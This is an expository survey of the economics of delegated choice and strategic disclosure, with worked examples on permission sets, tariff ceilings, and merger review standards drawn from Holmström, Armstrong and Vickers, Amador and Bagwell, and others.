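# Delegated search and strategic disclosure: how an informed agent steers a choice, and what limits it

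## Choosing from options that someone else found

In delegated choice, one party chooses among options that another, better-informed party has found. A company's headquarters picks from the investments its divisions put forward. A university administration approves or rejects the scholar a department wants to hire. A competition authority rules on the merger two firms propose without seeing the other mergers they might have proposed. In economists' terms, the principal sets the rules and lives with the result, and the agent finds and presents the options. Because the agent has its own preferences, it may withhold the option the principal would have liked best.

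The arrangement is common in large firms. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) cites a 1984 survey of 121 multinationals. In that survey, 88 percent of respondents said that projects started at the bottom of the organisation and 70 percent said that the centre made the decisions, so at least 58 percent said both. Shoppers face the same problem. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who chooses which chart to show the buyer. On the chart he chooses, one particular model has the lower lifetime cost, and every figure may be right.

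A candidate is any option the agent has found, whether or not the principal ever hears of it (economists often say "project"). The agent's proposal is the candidate or candidates it shows the principal. The agent's steering power is how far it can move the outcome from the principal's best available candidate by choosing what to show.

Each candidate has a value x to the principal and a value y to the agent, in the notation of *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018). If the principal rejects every candidate, the status quo continues and both sides get 0. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) uses u for the agent's payoff and v + αu for the principal's, where α is the weight the principal gives to the agent's interests, so u corresponds to y and v + αu to x.

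### An example with three candidates

Suppose the agent has found three candidates, worth (9, 1), (6, 5) and (2, 8), with the principal's value first in each pair. The principal sees only the one that the agent proposes.

If the principal has no rule and takes anything better than the status quo, the agent proposes the third candidate, which gives the agent 8 and the principal 2. If the principal had seen all three candidates, it would have chosen the first and got 9. Economists call that benchmark the first best and the shortfall from it, here 7, the principal's regret.

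The principal can do better by announcing in advance which candidates it will accept. These candidates form a permission set (also called a "delegation set" or "eligible set"). The simplest kind comes from a threshold rule, under which the principal accepts any candidate worth at least a stated amount to it. A threshold of 5 rules out the third candidate. The agent then proposes the second, which it values at 5, over the first, which it values at 1, and the principal gets 6. A threshold of 7 leaves only the first candidate, and the principal gets the full 9.

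The higher threshold does better here only because the first candidate happens to exist. Without it, a principal with a threshold of 7 gets nothing, even though the agent could have offered a candidate worth 6.

| Principal's rule | Principal gets, all three exist | Principal gets, first one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything above 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Accept only x of 5 or more | 6 | 6 |
| Accept only x of 7 or more | 9 | 0 |
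| First best | 9 | 6 |

A principal may not know whether the first candidate exists. If the chance that it does is p, the strict rule yields 9p on average and the looser rule yields a certain 6, so the strict rule is better only when p is above two thirds. At even odds, the strict rule yields 4.5 on average.

The principal would like a rule that accepts the second candidate only when the first does not exist. It cannot enforce one because it cannot check that a candidate is missing, and an agent holding both would say that it had found only the second. So a stricter rule leaves the agent less room to steer, but it also rejects more acceptable candidates when nothing better was available.

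In the example, it matters that the parties rank the options differently and that the principal can refuse them all. Guo and Shmaya point out that if the parties agreed on the ranking, the agent would propose their shared favourite and the principal would approve it. If the principal had to choose one of the proposed options, the agent would propose only its own favourite, and the principal would get 2 again.

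### Hiding and lying

The thresholds work because the principal can check what it sees. If the agent could misrepresent the third candidate as (9, 1), no threshold would help. Most of the models therefore assume that proposals are verifiable, meaning that the agent can hide a candidate but cannot fake one. In Guo and Shmaya's notation, the proposal P must satisfy P ⊆ A, where A is the set of candidates that exist. Armstrong and Vickers require only that the two sides have the same information about the proposed candidate at the moment of choice. Its outcome may still be uncertain, in which case x and y can be expected values.

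Two papers give practical grounds for the assumption. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them. He cannot misreport them, because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a one-ounce diamond. A seller who says it weighs at least half an ounce is vague but truthful, while one who says it weighs two ounces is lying. Sellers who tell the truth can guarantee it in writing, so a buyer can treat an unguaranteed claim as if the seller had said nothing, and the seller can choose only how much of the truth to tell.

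The assumption has limits. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which a patient cannot test. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, add that checking may be impractical when the two parties deal only once, or when checking is very expensive, as with a government policy. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), by Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, the principal can pay to inspect a proposal, and the agent may misreport when it thinks an inspection is unlikely.

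Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) study a middle case in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, where the principal knows there are N candidates and must select exactly one. The agent may misdescribe a candidate but may not overstate its profit to the principal. It can still steer the choice by understating the value of candidates it dislikes, for instance by reporting the (9, 1) candidate as worth 1 to the principal, but it cannot hide a candidate. Guo and Shmaya regard this as a large difference, since an agent that cannot hide candidates no longer controls which ones the principal can consider.

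### Keeping to the announced rule

Commitment is the principal's ability to keep to an announced rule even when it would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the principal has announced a threshold of 7 and the agent proposes (6, 5). The principal gets 6 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so without commitment it will accept. The agent can foresee this, so the announcement does not change what it proposes. Even when (9, 1) is available, the agent will propose (2, 8), which gives it more than (6, 5) and which the principal will still accept because 2 is better than 0.

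The principal is therefore worse off when it rejects a decent proposal, but doing so gets it better proposals on other occasions. In most of the delegation models, the principal can bind itself completely, which is a strong assumption about any real organisation. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, relax this assumption. They first treat the degree of commitment as given, then derive it from an infinitely repeated relationship in which a principal that breaks its word today risks losing future dealings.

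Work on evidence and persuasion usually assumes the opposite, that the decision maker cannot commit to a rule in advance. In Milgrom's model, the buyer reads the salesman's report and then does what is best for himself given what he now believes. He cannot commit beforehand to ignoring a report that bears on his decision. Any constraint on the salesman therefore has to come from the buyer's inferences.

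### What the principal knows about the hidden candidates

A principal that cannot see the candidates may still know a good deal about them. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model, it knows how many candidates the agent examines, n, and the probability distribution from which the agent draws them. Armstrong and Vickers make the number random. The agent has exactly n candidates with probability qₙ, and the principal knows these probabilities but not the actual number. Guo and Shmaya give the principal no probabilities. They have in mind a principal facing a kind of decision for the first time, or a university that oversees hiring in departments whose job markets have little in common. Such a principal cannot maximise its average payoff, so Guo and Shmaya look for the rule that minimises its worst-case regret.

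Knowing the number of candidates can help the principal a lot. Suppose the principal is sure that there are three, and the agent may propose several at once. The principal can then announce that it will pick its own favourite if it sees three proposals and will otherwise pick nothing. In the example, the agent proposes all three because it prefers the 1 it gets from the first candidate to 0, and the principal gets 9. Guo and Shmaya describe this method in a footnote. It fails if the principal is unsure of the number, because the principal then can't tell whether the agent is hiding candidates or simply found fewer.

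The models also differ on whether the principal can observe y, the agent's gain. A principal that sees only x can still use a threshold rule, but one that also sees y can require a higher x when y is high. In some versions the agent has to spend effort to find candidates, so a rule that is too strict may leave it with little reason to look.

### Why the principal does not simply pay

If x and y in the example are both sums of money, the principal does better by setting a threshold than by paying the agent for good proposals, an economist's first instinct. To get the first candidate instead of the third, the principal would have to make up the agent's loss of 7, which would leave the principal with 2, the same as with no rule. To get the second, it would have to pay 3 and would keep 3, which is better than no rule. With a threshold of 5, it gets 6 and pays nothing.

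Payment is often unavailable anyway. Kleinberg and Kleinberg observe that a regulator can accept or reject a company's proposal but cannot pay the company more or less depending on its contents. Hajiaghayi and Shin give the example of financial advisers whose contracts do not tie their pay to the client's returns. Armstrong and Vickers assume more generally that monetary incentives are "impossible, or not credible".

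Firms can legally pay bonuses, but they may still have reason to pay a fixed wage, because most agents do several jobs at once and some of those jobs are hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills has a motive to neglect everything the test leaves out. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) builds a model on this idea that can explain fixed wages even where employers have good, objective measures of output and workers would respond strongly to incentive pay. A manager on a fixed wage still has to choose projects, and limiting the manager's options is then one of the few ways left to influence that choice.

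Leaving out payment also simplifies the theory. When a principal cannot promise payments that depend on the decision, its contract reduces to a set of decisions from which the agent picks (Alonso and Matouschek, *Optimal delegation*, 2008). *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Shin, Rezaei and Hajiaghayi, 2023) starts from the same simplification. Kleinberg and Kleinberg mention that some economists also let the principal make certain proposals more troublesome, for example by requiring extra paperwork, without forbidding them or transferring money.

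### Three literatures

Optimal delegation, the oldest of the three literatures, studies how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal does. Bengt Holmström began it with his Stanford dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, dated December 1977 in Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*. His essay "On the Theory of Delegation" followed in 1984. In his model, every decision on a scale is feasible, but only the agent knows the circumstances that make one decision better than another. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano took up the problem in 1991, and Alonso and Matouschek treated it systematically in 2008. Holmström is better known for his work on incentive pay, but his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his career moved from models of pay alone towards models in which firms make wide use of nonfinancial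 instruments.

Mark Armstrong and John Vickers founded the study of delegated project search. A problem in merger policy led them to ask which proposals a principal should accept when it cannot see what else the agent could have proposed. They circulated a first paper in 2007 and published the final version, *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, in *Econometrica* in January 2010. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* also covers cases in which the principal can pay the agent or use schemes more complex than a permission set. In 2018, Kleinberg and Kleinberg brought the model into computer science and asked instead how much the principal loses by delegating, compared with searching for itself with the same effort. Much of the recent work comes from computer scientists, and the reading list that Hajiaghayi and Shin published in July 2025 includes three papers from that year.

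The study of persuasion with verifiable evidence goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. Both asked how much an informed party will reveal when it can stay silent but cannot lie, and what the other side should infer from its silence. Milgrom credited Grossman with essentially the same argument, which economists now call unravelling. He used the term "persuasion game" for any encounter in which an interested party supplies information to influence a decision, including in courtrooms and regulatory hearings as well as shops. In his basic model, the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom suggested removing this ability by making the number of facts random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea. Armstrong and Vickers later used a similar restriction in their model, where the principal cannot verify how many candidates the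 agent has found.

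## Tariff ceilings: limiting how far a biased decision-maker can go

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate ceilings on their tariffs, and each government may set any tariff up to its ceiling. Many charge less than the ceiling allows, and trade economists call the gap binding overhang. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2009* described overhang as a prominent feature of most members' commitments. Bouet and Laborde estimated in 2010 that world trade would fall by 9.9 percent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the ceilings.

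*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) shows that a ceiling that loose can be the best agreement available, even though it looks weak. In the model, two governments sign an agreement before they know how hard the importing country's producers will lobby for protection. The importing government later learns how strong this pressure is, which the other government cannot observe, and sets its tariff. The principal is the pair of governments at the time of signing, who want to maximize expected total welfare. The agent is the importing government after signing.

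The importing government, the agent here, leans towards high tariffs because a tariff pushes down the price that foreign exporters receive, and it does not count their loss. Without any limit, the tariff would always be too high, but a permanently fixed tariff could not be adjusted to what the government later learns. Payments between the governments could solve the problem, but WTO rules do not require them and governments rarely use them in disputes.

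### Deriving the best cap

In Holmström's model, the state s is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent observes it. The principal wants the action a to match the state and loses (a − s)². The agent wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed bias b and loses (a − s − b)². The principal announces a permission set, and the agent picks its favourite action from it. The principal's first-best loss is zero, so its actual loss equals its regret.

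Suppose the principal permits every action up to a cap c. In states below c − b, the agent takes its favourite action, s + b, and the principal loses b². In higher states the agent would like to go past the cap, so it takes c, and the principal loses (c − s)². The expected loss is therefore

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The expected loss at that cap is b² − 4b³/3.

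A cap of 1 − b is optimal because it is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. The cap binds in the states from 1 − 2b to 1, and the average of those states is 1 − b. The principal needs no floor, because the agent never wants an action below b.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with best cap | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
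| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Without delegation, the principal picks 0.5 every time and loses 1/12 on average. At a bias of 0.4, giving the agent full freedom roughly doubles that loss, but delegating with a cap makes it slightly smaller. At a bias of 0.5, the cap binds in every state and the agent always chooses 0.5, as the principal would have done alone. Delegation is worthless at this bias and at any larger one.

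When the agent's preferred tariff is below the cap, the cap does nothing to reduce the bias in its choice. With a bias of b = 0.25, the agent gets exactly the tariff it wants in half of all states.

### The same logic with tariffs

In Amador and Bagwell's trade example, the good would cost 0.57 without a tariff, and a tariff of 0.167 would end trade. Political pressure is the weight the importing government puts on its producers' profits. At a weight of 1, the government values a dollar of profit the same as a dollar to consumers, and at 1.6 it values the profit 60 percent more. If all weights from 1 to 1.6 are equally likely, the best tariff ceiling under their formula is 0.094.

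| Weight on producers | Jointly best tariff | Tariff the importer prefers | Tariff under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1.15 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 1.30 | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 1.45 | 0.094 | 0.117 | 0.094 |
| 1.60 | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

The ceiling binds for weights above 1.3. At 1.45, the middle of that upper range, the jointly best tariff equals the ceiling, as in Holmström's example. For weights below 1.3, the tariff is set below the ceiling, a gap called overhang. These tariffs are still too high, but a ceiling low enough to correct them would do more harm in the years of heavy pressure.

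When the weight is 1.6, the ceiling is below even the jointly best tariff, so waiving it would raise the governments' total welfare. But a government that expected waivers would claim to be under heavy pressure every year. The ceiling therefore works only if the governments commit to it, though their commitment may not need to be perfect. In Alonso and Matouschek's repeated game, a cap is still the best arrangement for almost all distributions of the state, provided the bias is small.

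An agreement could also allow higher tariffs to governments that first go through some wasteful procedure. Amador and Bagwell find that, under their conditions, this does not improve on the plain ceiling. Payments between governments would improve on it if little of the money were lost in the transfer. No ceiling helps if the equally likely weights run up to 1.75, where the jointly best policy is to stop trade. In that case, the best agreement leaves the importing government free to set any tariff.

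Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, apply the theory to the authority to negotiate tariffs, which US legislation has delegated since the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934. They again give conditions under which a cap is best.

### When a single range is best, and when gaps are better

Instead of permitting one unbroken range of actions, which economists call interval delegation, the principal could also forbid some actions in the middle. In Holmström's example this only does harm. Suppose b is 0.25 and the principal forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent whose favourite action lies in the gap chooses the nearer end instead. Half the time this moves the action closer to what the principal wants, and half the time it moves it further away. The average distance is still 0.25, but it now varies between 0.15 and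 0.35, and the expected loss in those states rises from 0.0625 to 0.0658. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that when all states are equally likely, a gap hurts any principal who dislikes risk, meaning one whose payoff is strictly concave.

The argument fails when lower states are much more common than higher ones, because the gap then moves many actions down and only a few up. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) shows that, with a constant bias b, a single range is best as long as the probability density never falls at a proportional rate above 1/b. For a gap to improve on a single range, the density would have to drop by about a third for every 0.1 increase in the state when b = 0.25, and by almost two thirds when b = 0.1. This fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that a single range is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

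Gaps between permitted actions can also help when an agent reacts too weakly to the state. Suppose an adviser's favourite action is 0.5 + 0.1(s − 0.5), which is always between 0.45 and 0.55. If the adviser can choose freely, the principal's average loss is 0.068. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the adviser picks the lower action in the lower half of states and the higher one in the upper half, and the loss falls to 0.021. Melumad and Shibano proved a result of this kind in 1991. As Ball and Gao summarise it, permitting two actions is best when states are equally likely, losses are squared and the bias is sensitive enough to the state.

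The conditions in Amador and Bagwell also cover payoffs that are not quadratic. Suppose the agent prefers higher actions than the principal does, and their payoffs differ by an amount that depends only on the action. A cap is then best in a broad range of settings if the density never falls and the agent's payoff is at most twice as concave as the principal's. Concavity here measures how quickly losses grow as the action moves away from the favourite. In the tariff example, the agent's payoff is 1.5 times as concave as the principal's, which is within this limit.

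The case for a ceiling also depends on the state being able to take any value in a range. Suppose instead that it is either 0 or 1 and that b is 0.25. If the principal permits only 0 and 1, the agent chooses 0 in the low state, because its favourite there, 0.25, is closer to 0 than to 1. The principal gets its first best, which no unbroken range containing both actions could deliver. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, compare this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who think the defendant either committed murder or did nothing may want to compromise on manslaughter, and the judge forbids it. Similarly, Bagwell found in 2009 that the best tariff agreement is not a ceiling when political pressure has only two possible levels.

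*Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives conditions under which the best permission set consists of separate points, or of both points and ranges. One example is a hospital that lets volunteers choose among fixed shifts but not set their own hours.

### The ally principle

In Holmström's model, the principal sets a higher cap for a less biased agent and does better by delegating to that agent. Political scientists who study how legislatures delegate to agencies call the preference for less biased agents the ally principle. Whether the principle holds depends on the details of the model.

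With only two states, 0 and 1, a principal that permits only actions 0 and 1 gets its first best whether the agent's bias is 0.1 or 0.4, so it has no reason to prefer the less biased agent. When there are more states, Anesi and Seidmann find that if the bias grows slightly, the principal usually permits the same number of actions but moves them all up a little. It removes an action only at certain critical values of the bias.

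They also find that for intermediate biases the principal can do better with a less knowledgeable agent. Suppose b is 0.2. With an expert who sees the exact state, the principal's expected loss under the best cap is 0.029. With an equally biased amateur who can tell only whether the state is above or below 0.5, the principal can reduce the loss to 0.021 by permitting just two actions, 0.25 and 0.75. When the state is low, the amateur expects its own ideal action to be 0.45 on average, so it picks 0.25, as the principal would wish. An expert offered the same two actions would switch to 0.75 as soon as the state passed 0.3, but the amateur can't do this because it can't distinguish between states below 0.5.

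### When the principal does not know the bias

Suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. A principal that knew the bias would set a cap of 0.9 if it were 0.1 and 0.6 if it were 0.4. A principal that doesn't know the bias can't solve the problem by offering both caps and letting the agent choose, because either kind of agent would take 0.9.

If the principal sets one cap for both, the best cap minimises the average of the two loss formulas. That cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or 0.71. It is stricter than the 0.75 the principal would set for an agent known to have the average bias of 0.25, because squaring gives the larger bias more weight. The expected loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the principal knew which agent it had.

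Tanner asks whether a different menu could separate the more biased agent from the less biased one. The principal could let the agent choose between a wide range of actions with a gap in the middle and a narrower range of moderate actions. The less biased agent takes the wide range because it sometimes wants the low actions that the narrower range leaves out. The more biased agent hardly ever wants those and would rather keep the middle actions, so the choice reveals which type the agent is. In principle, a legislature could sort its committees this way, with the less ideological committee choosing the guidelines that permit more extreme bills.

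Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the principal dislikes risk, because the gap makes outcomes more variable. Tanner considers losses that grow as a power of the distance between the action and the state. If the power is 2 or more, a single cap for everyone is best, regardless of how many kinds of agent there are or how likely each is. If the power is below 2 and every bias is below one half, a menu does better. Squared losses, the textbook case, have the lowest power for which the single-cap result holds.

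### When the agent must first learn the state

In Holmström's model, the agent knows the state from the start, but a policy adviser usually has to do some research first, and the principal cannot see how hard the adviser works. In Ball and Gao's model, effort raises the chance that the agent learns the state. Otherwise, the agent must choose without knowing it.

A gap in the permitted actions can now be useful even with equally likely states and squared losses. Let b be 0.1. An uninformed agent would choose 0.6, while an uninformed principal would choose 0.5. Suppose the principal forbids every action between 0.5 and 0.7. The uninformed agent is then indifferent between 0.5 and 0.7, and the model assumes that it breaks ties in the principal's favour, so it chooses 0.5. The gap raises the uninformed agent's expected loss by 0.01, which gives it a reason to gather information, and lowers the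 principal's expected loss from an uninformed choice by 0.01. An informed agent sometimes finds its favourite action forbidden, but this adds only about 0.0007 to the principal's expected loss.

Ball and Gao prove that in this setting, when the bias is at most 0.25, a cap and a gap around the action the agent would choose if uninformed are best for every cost of effort. With larger biases, a range without a gap can be best. In some cases the principal should add a single isolated action so high that neither side would ideally want it in any state. The agent uses this action only on learning that the state is very high, and the chance to use it gives the agent another reason to learn the state.

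The ally principle fails more seriously here. An unbiased agent has the same uninformed favourite as the principal, so a gap that makes ignorance worse for the agent makes it equally worse for the principal. If the agent is slightly biased, their favourites differ, and the principal can forbid the agent's while still allowing its own. The effect is modest. In Ball and Gao's example, the best bias for the principal is never more than about 0.045, whereas delegating to an informed agent is worthwhile for biases up to 0.5.

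*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about beliefs. When information is costly, an agent tends to look for confirmation of what it already expects. The principal therefore gains from hiring an agent who is initially less certain than the principal about which action is best.

### What the agent cannot hide

In all these versions, the principal knows every possible action in advance, and every action is always available. Amador and colleagues set up the standard model with a fixed range of feasible actions and one piece of private information, the state. In the tariff case, the importing government can hide how hard its producers are lobbying, but everyone knows that a 7 percent tariff is possible.

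A strict limit is much less risky for tariffs than for mergers. However tight the tariff cap, the agent can always take some permitted action, so the principal is never left with nothing. A competition authority ruling on a proposed merger may be left with nothing if no acceptable merger is available.

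## Merger review: firms choose which deal to propose

Suppose a firm can merge with either of two rivals, but not both. Merger A would raise the merging firms' profit by 10 and cost consumers 2. Merger B would raise profit by 4 and bring consumers 6. Total welfare, the sum of the two effects, rises by 8 under A and by 10 under B. A competition authority that wants the highest total welfare prefers B, but it sees only the merger that the firms propose.

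If the authority accepts any merger that raises total welfare, the firms propose A. If it requires that consumers gain, they propose B. But when B is unavailable, the stricter authority rejects A and forgoes a gain of 8. If A always exists and B exists with probability p, the strict rule yields 10p on average and the looser rule yields 8, so the strict rule is better when p is above 0.8. This threshold stays the same if A is also uncertain, provided B is equally likely with or without A, because the two rules lead to different outcomes only when A exists.

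Competition economists call the looser rule a total welfare standard and the stricter one a consumer welfare standard. Many of them think policy should aim at total welfare, but most jurisdictions focus on consumers. In *Could Politicians Be More Right Than Economists?* (2002), Bruce Lyons argued that the jurisdictions might be right even if total welfare is the goal, because firms choose which merger to propose and a consumer standard pushes them towards mergers they would otherwise pass over. But Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz observed in 2006 that if mergers save only fixed costs, such as the cost of a second head office, a merger between competitors can never benefit consumers. A consumer standard would then block every such merger, including those that raise total welfare.

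### Deriving the best rule

Armstrong and Vickers look for the best set of mergers to permit, whatever its shape, instead of comparing two standards. A merger adds u to the firms' profit and v to consumers' welfare. The authority maximises v + αu, so it cares about total welfare if α = 1 and only about consumers if α = 0. The number of possible mergers is random, and each is drawn independently from the same distribution. The firms propose the permitted merger with the highest u.

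The firms' choice depends on how many candidate mergers the authority permits at each profit level u, but not on which ones. So whatever share it permits at a given u, the authority should permit the mergers with the highest v. The best permission set therefore consists of the mergers whose v is at least a threshold r(u), which can vary with the firms' profit.

If the authority refused a merger exactly on the threshold r(u), the firms would fall back on their next most profitable permitted merger, or on nothing. The authority should raise the threshold if it expects more from this fallback than from the refused merger, and lower it if it expects less. At the best threshold, r(u) + αu therefore equals the authority's expected payoff from the fallback. In the two-merger example, the authority makes the same comparison when it weighs 8 against 10p. When u is 0, the firms have no less profitable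 merger to fall back on, so r(0) = 0.

The calculation is simplest when the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Under that distribution, finding one candidate gives no information about how many others there are. Now raise u by a small amount du. The possible fallbacks now include permitted mergers with profits between u and u + du, and the chance that one exists is m(1 − G)f du. Here f is the probability density of profit at u, and G is the share of candidates at that profit whose v is below the threshold. A fallback in this band brings consumers V on average, where V is the mean of v among permitted mergers at that profit, whereas the expected value of the earlier fallback was equivalent to r. Therefore

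r′(u) + α = m(V − r)(1 − G)f.

For other distributions, Armstrong and Vickers replace m with φ″(x)/φ′(x), where φ(x) is the sum of qₙxⁿ over all n. Here x is the probability that a candidate either gives the firms less than u or falls outside the permission set.

Take the case where u and v are independent, each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal gives no weight to the agent's payoff. Then 1 − G is 1 − r, and V − r is half of that, so the equation becomes r′ = m(1 − r)²/2. With r(0) = 0, the solution is

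r(u) = mu/(2 + mu).

| Expected candidates, m | r at u = 0.5 | r at u = 1 | Payoff, accepting all | Payoff, best single threshold | Payoff, best rule r(u) | First best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.316 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.432 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.491 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.500 | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

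A principal that accepts everything never gets more than 0.5 on average, however many candidates the agent has, because the agent chooses without regard to v. With a good rule, the principal benefits from extra candidates, and most of that benefit comes from having any threshold at all. Letting the threshold rise with u adds only 0.025 when m is 10. A principal that cannot observe the agent's payoff, a case Armstrong and Vickers also studied, would therefore lose little in this example.

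### What makes the rule stricter

Every candidate in the table would benefit the principal, but under the best rule the principal refuses many of them. Armstrong and Vickers show that this is true whenever the agent sometimes has more than one candidate. The principal loses almost nothing by refusing a merger that is barely worth having, and the refusal may lead the firms to propose one that is worth much more.

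The rule is strictest for the mergers from which the firms gain most. Firms would propose a very profitable merger over almost any other available to them, so refusing it is more likely to lead them to propose an alternative. When α = 0, the threshold itself rises with the firms' gain, u. When α is positive, the gap between the best threshold and the naive one, −αu, grows with u. Under the naive threshold, the authority would approve every merger it likes.

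The principal usually sets a stricter rule when there are more candidates. If the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, the threshold rises at every positive u as m rises. For other distributions, Armstrong and Vickers prove that the principal permits a smaller fraction of candidates if the extra ones come from an independent source and the original distribution meets two regularity conditions.

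Without those conditions the result can fail. Suppose the agent usually has no candidates but occasionally has two. The rule matters only when there are two, so the principal sets a strict rule for that case. If the agent always has one more candidate than before, it usually has exactly one. The principal does not want to lose that candidate, so it relaxes the rule.

The principal also permits a larger fraction when it puts more weight on the agent's payoff, which is broadly consistent with the ally principle. In Armstrong and Vickers's numerical examples, it permits more when u and v are positively correlated, because an agent acting in its own interest then tends to pick candidates that are good for the principal too.

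In the merger example, the gain to consumers, v, can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the profit gain, u, can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the authority wants to maximise total welfare. If it judged each merger on its own merits, it would accept one with a profit gain of 1 even if consumers lost almost as much. If it expects two candidates, the best rule accepts such a merger only when consumers lose no more than 0.30. If it expects ten, consumers must gain at least 0.36. Only if it happens to expect exactly four is the best threshold 0 at every profit level, which makes the pure consumer welfare standard the right rule for an authority that cares about total welfare.

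The same argument applies inside companies. Armstrong and Vickers conclude that a chief executive should not generally approve every project whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital. Barry, Carlin and colleagues report in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that nearly 80 percent of surveyed chief financial officers use an elevated hurdle rate, meaning a required return above that cost. But in their model, a high hurdle gives the firm an advantage in bargaining with the other parties to a project, so the survey figure is weak evidence that firms are responding to hidden candidates.

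### When the agent has to search

The discussion so far assumes that the agent starts with a set of candidates. If the agent must work to find them, the best rule may accept some proposals that are worse for the principal than the status quo, so that the agent keeps searching.

In Armstrong and Vickers's simplest search model, the agent pays a cost C for each new candidate and can keep looking for as long as it likes. Neither side minds delay. They prove that the best threshold is a straight line that falls as u rises, whatever the distribution of payoffs. With u uniform between 0 and 1, v uniform between −1 and 1 and α = 0, it is approximately

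r(u) = 1 − 1.86C(1 + 1.73u),

for search costs up to about 0.4.

| Search cost C | Threshold at u = 0 | Threshold at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.52 |

When each search costs the agent 0.3, the principal's best rule accepts some candidates that harm the principal, provided the agent's payoff is above about 0.46. If the principal refused all harmful candidates and accepted all others, half of the agent's finds would pass, and those would be worth 0.5 to the agent on average. Each search would then bring the agent 0.25 on average, less than its cost, so the agent would not search and the principal would get nothing. Under the best rule, a search brings the agent exactly 0.3 on average, and the principal gets 0.44 on average, even counting the harmful proposals it accepts.

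The threshold slopes down because the principal wants to encourage search while giving up as little as possible. For a given v, admitting a candidate with a higher u gives the agent more reason to search. The principal in effect ranks candidates by v + γu, where γ measures how much it values the agent's extra incentive, so the threshold is a straight line.

Delay makes the incentive problem worse. When both sides are extremely impatient, Armstrong and Vickers find that the best threshold is a straight line starting from zero. The principal again accepts some candidates it would rather not have, because doing so motivates the agent to find one sooner. If the agent's effort doesn't affect how quickly candidates arrive, the principal has no reason to do this and should accept exactly the candidates it likes.

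Merging firms often know their rivals well, so the model with ready-made candidates probably fits them better. A manager who must find investments is closer to the search model. The two models call for thresholds that slope in opposite directions, so a principal needs some idea of whether the agent already had its candidates or had to search for them.

### Paying for a better proposal

In the published version of their model, Armstrong and Vickers also let the principal pay the agent to choose a desirable project. In the example of the two mergers, suppose an authority that cares about total welfare can move money between consumers and firms without loss. It pays the firms whatever consumers gain from a merger and charges them whatever consumers lose. A is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the firms, and B is worth 4 + 6 = 10. The firms propose B when they have it and A when they do not, so the authority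 gets the first best without refusing a good merger. An authority that cares only about consumers would gain nothing from this scheme, because the payment for B uses up consumers' entire gain of 6.

Suppose the principal instead hires the agent for a fixed fee, agreed before either side knows which projects will turn up. An agent that expects to benefit from its projects will accept a lower fee, so the principal recovers the agent's expected gain. The principal should then choose the permission set as if α were 1.

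### Why larger mergers need a tougher standard

Armstrong and Vickers assume that all candidates look alike until their payoffs are known. In practice, an authority can see at once whether a firm plans to buy a small rival or a large one. Nocke and Whinston (2013), in *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, show that the authority should use this information.

Nocke and Whinston consider an industry where firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to produce. One firm can merge with any one of several others, and each merger would cut costs by an uncertain amount. The authority wants to maximise consumers' expected gain but cannot see the mergers that the firms don't propose. The firms always propose the larger of two mergers when it is better for consumers, and sometimes when it is worse. If two mergers bring consumers the same gain, each must leave the merged firm's unit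 cost the same amount below the partner's original cost. The larger merged firm earns that saving on more units, so its profit rises by more.

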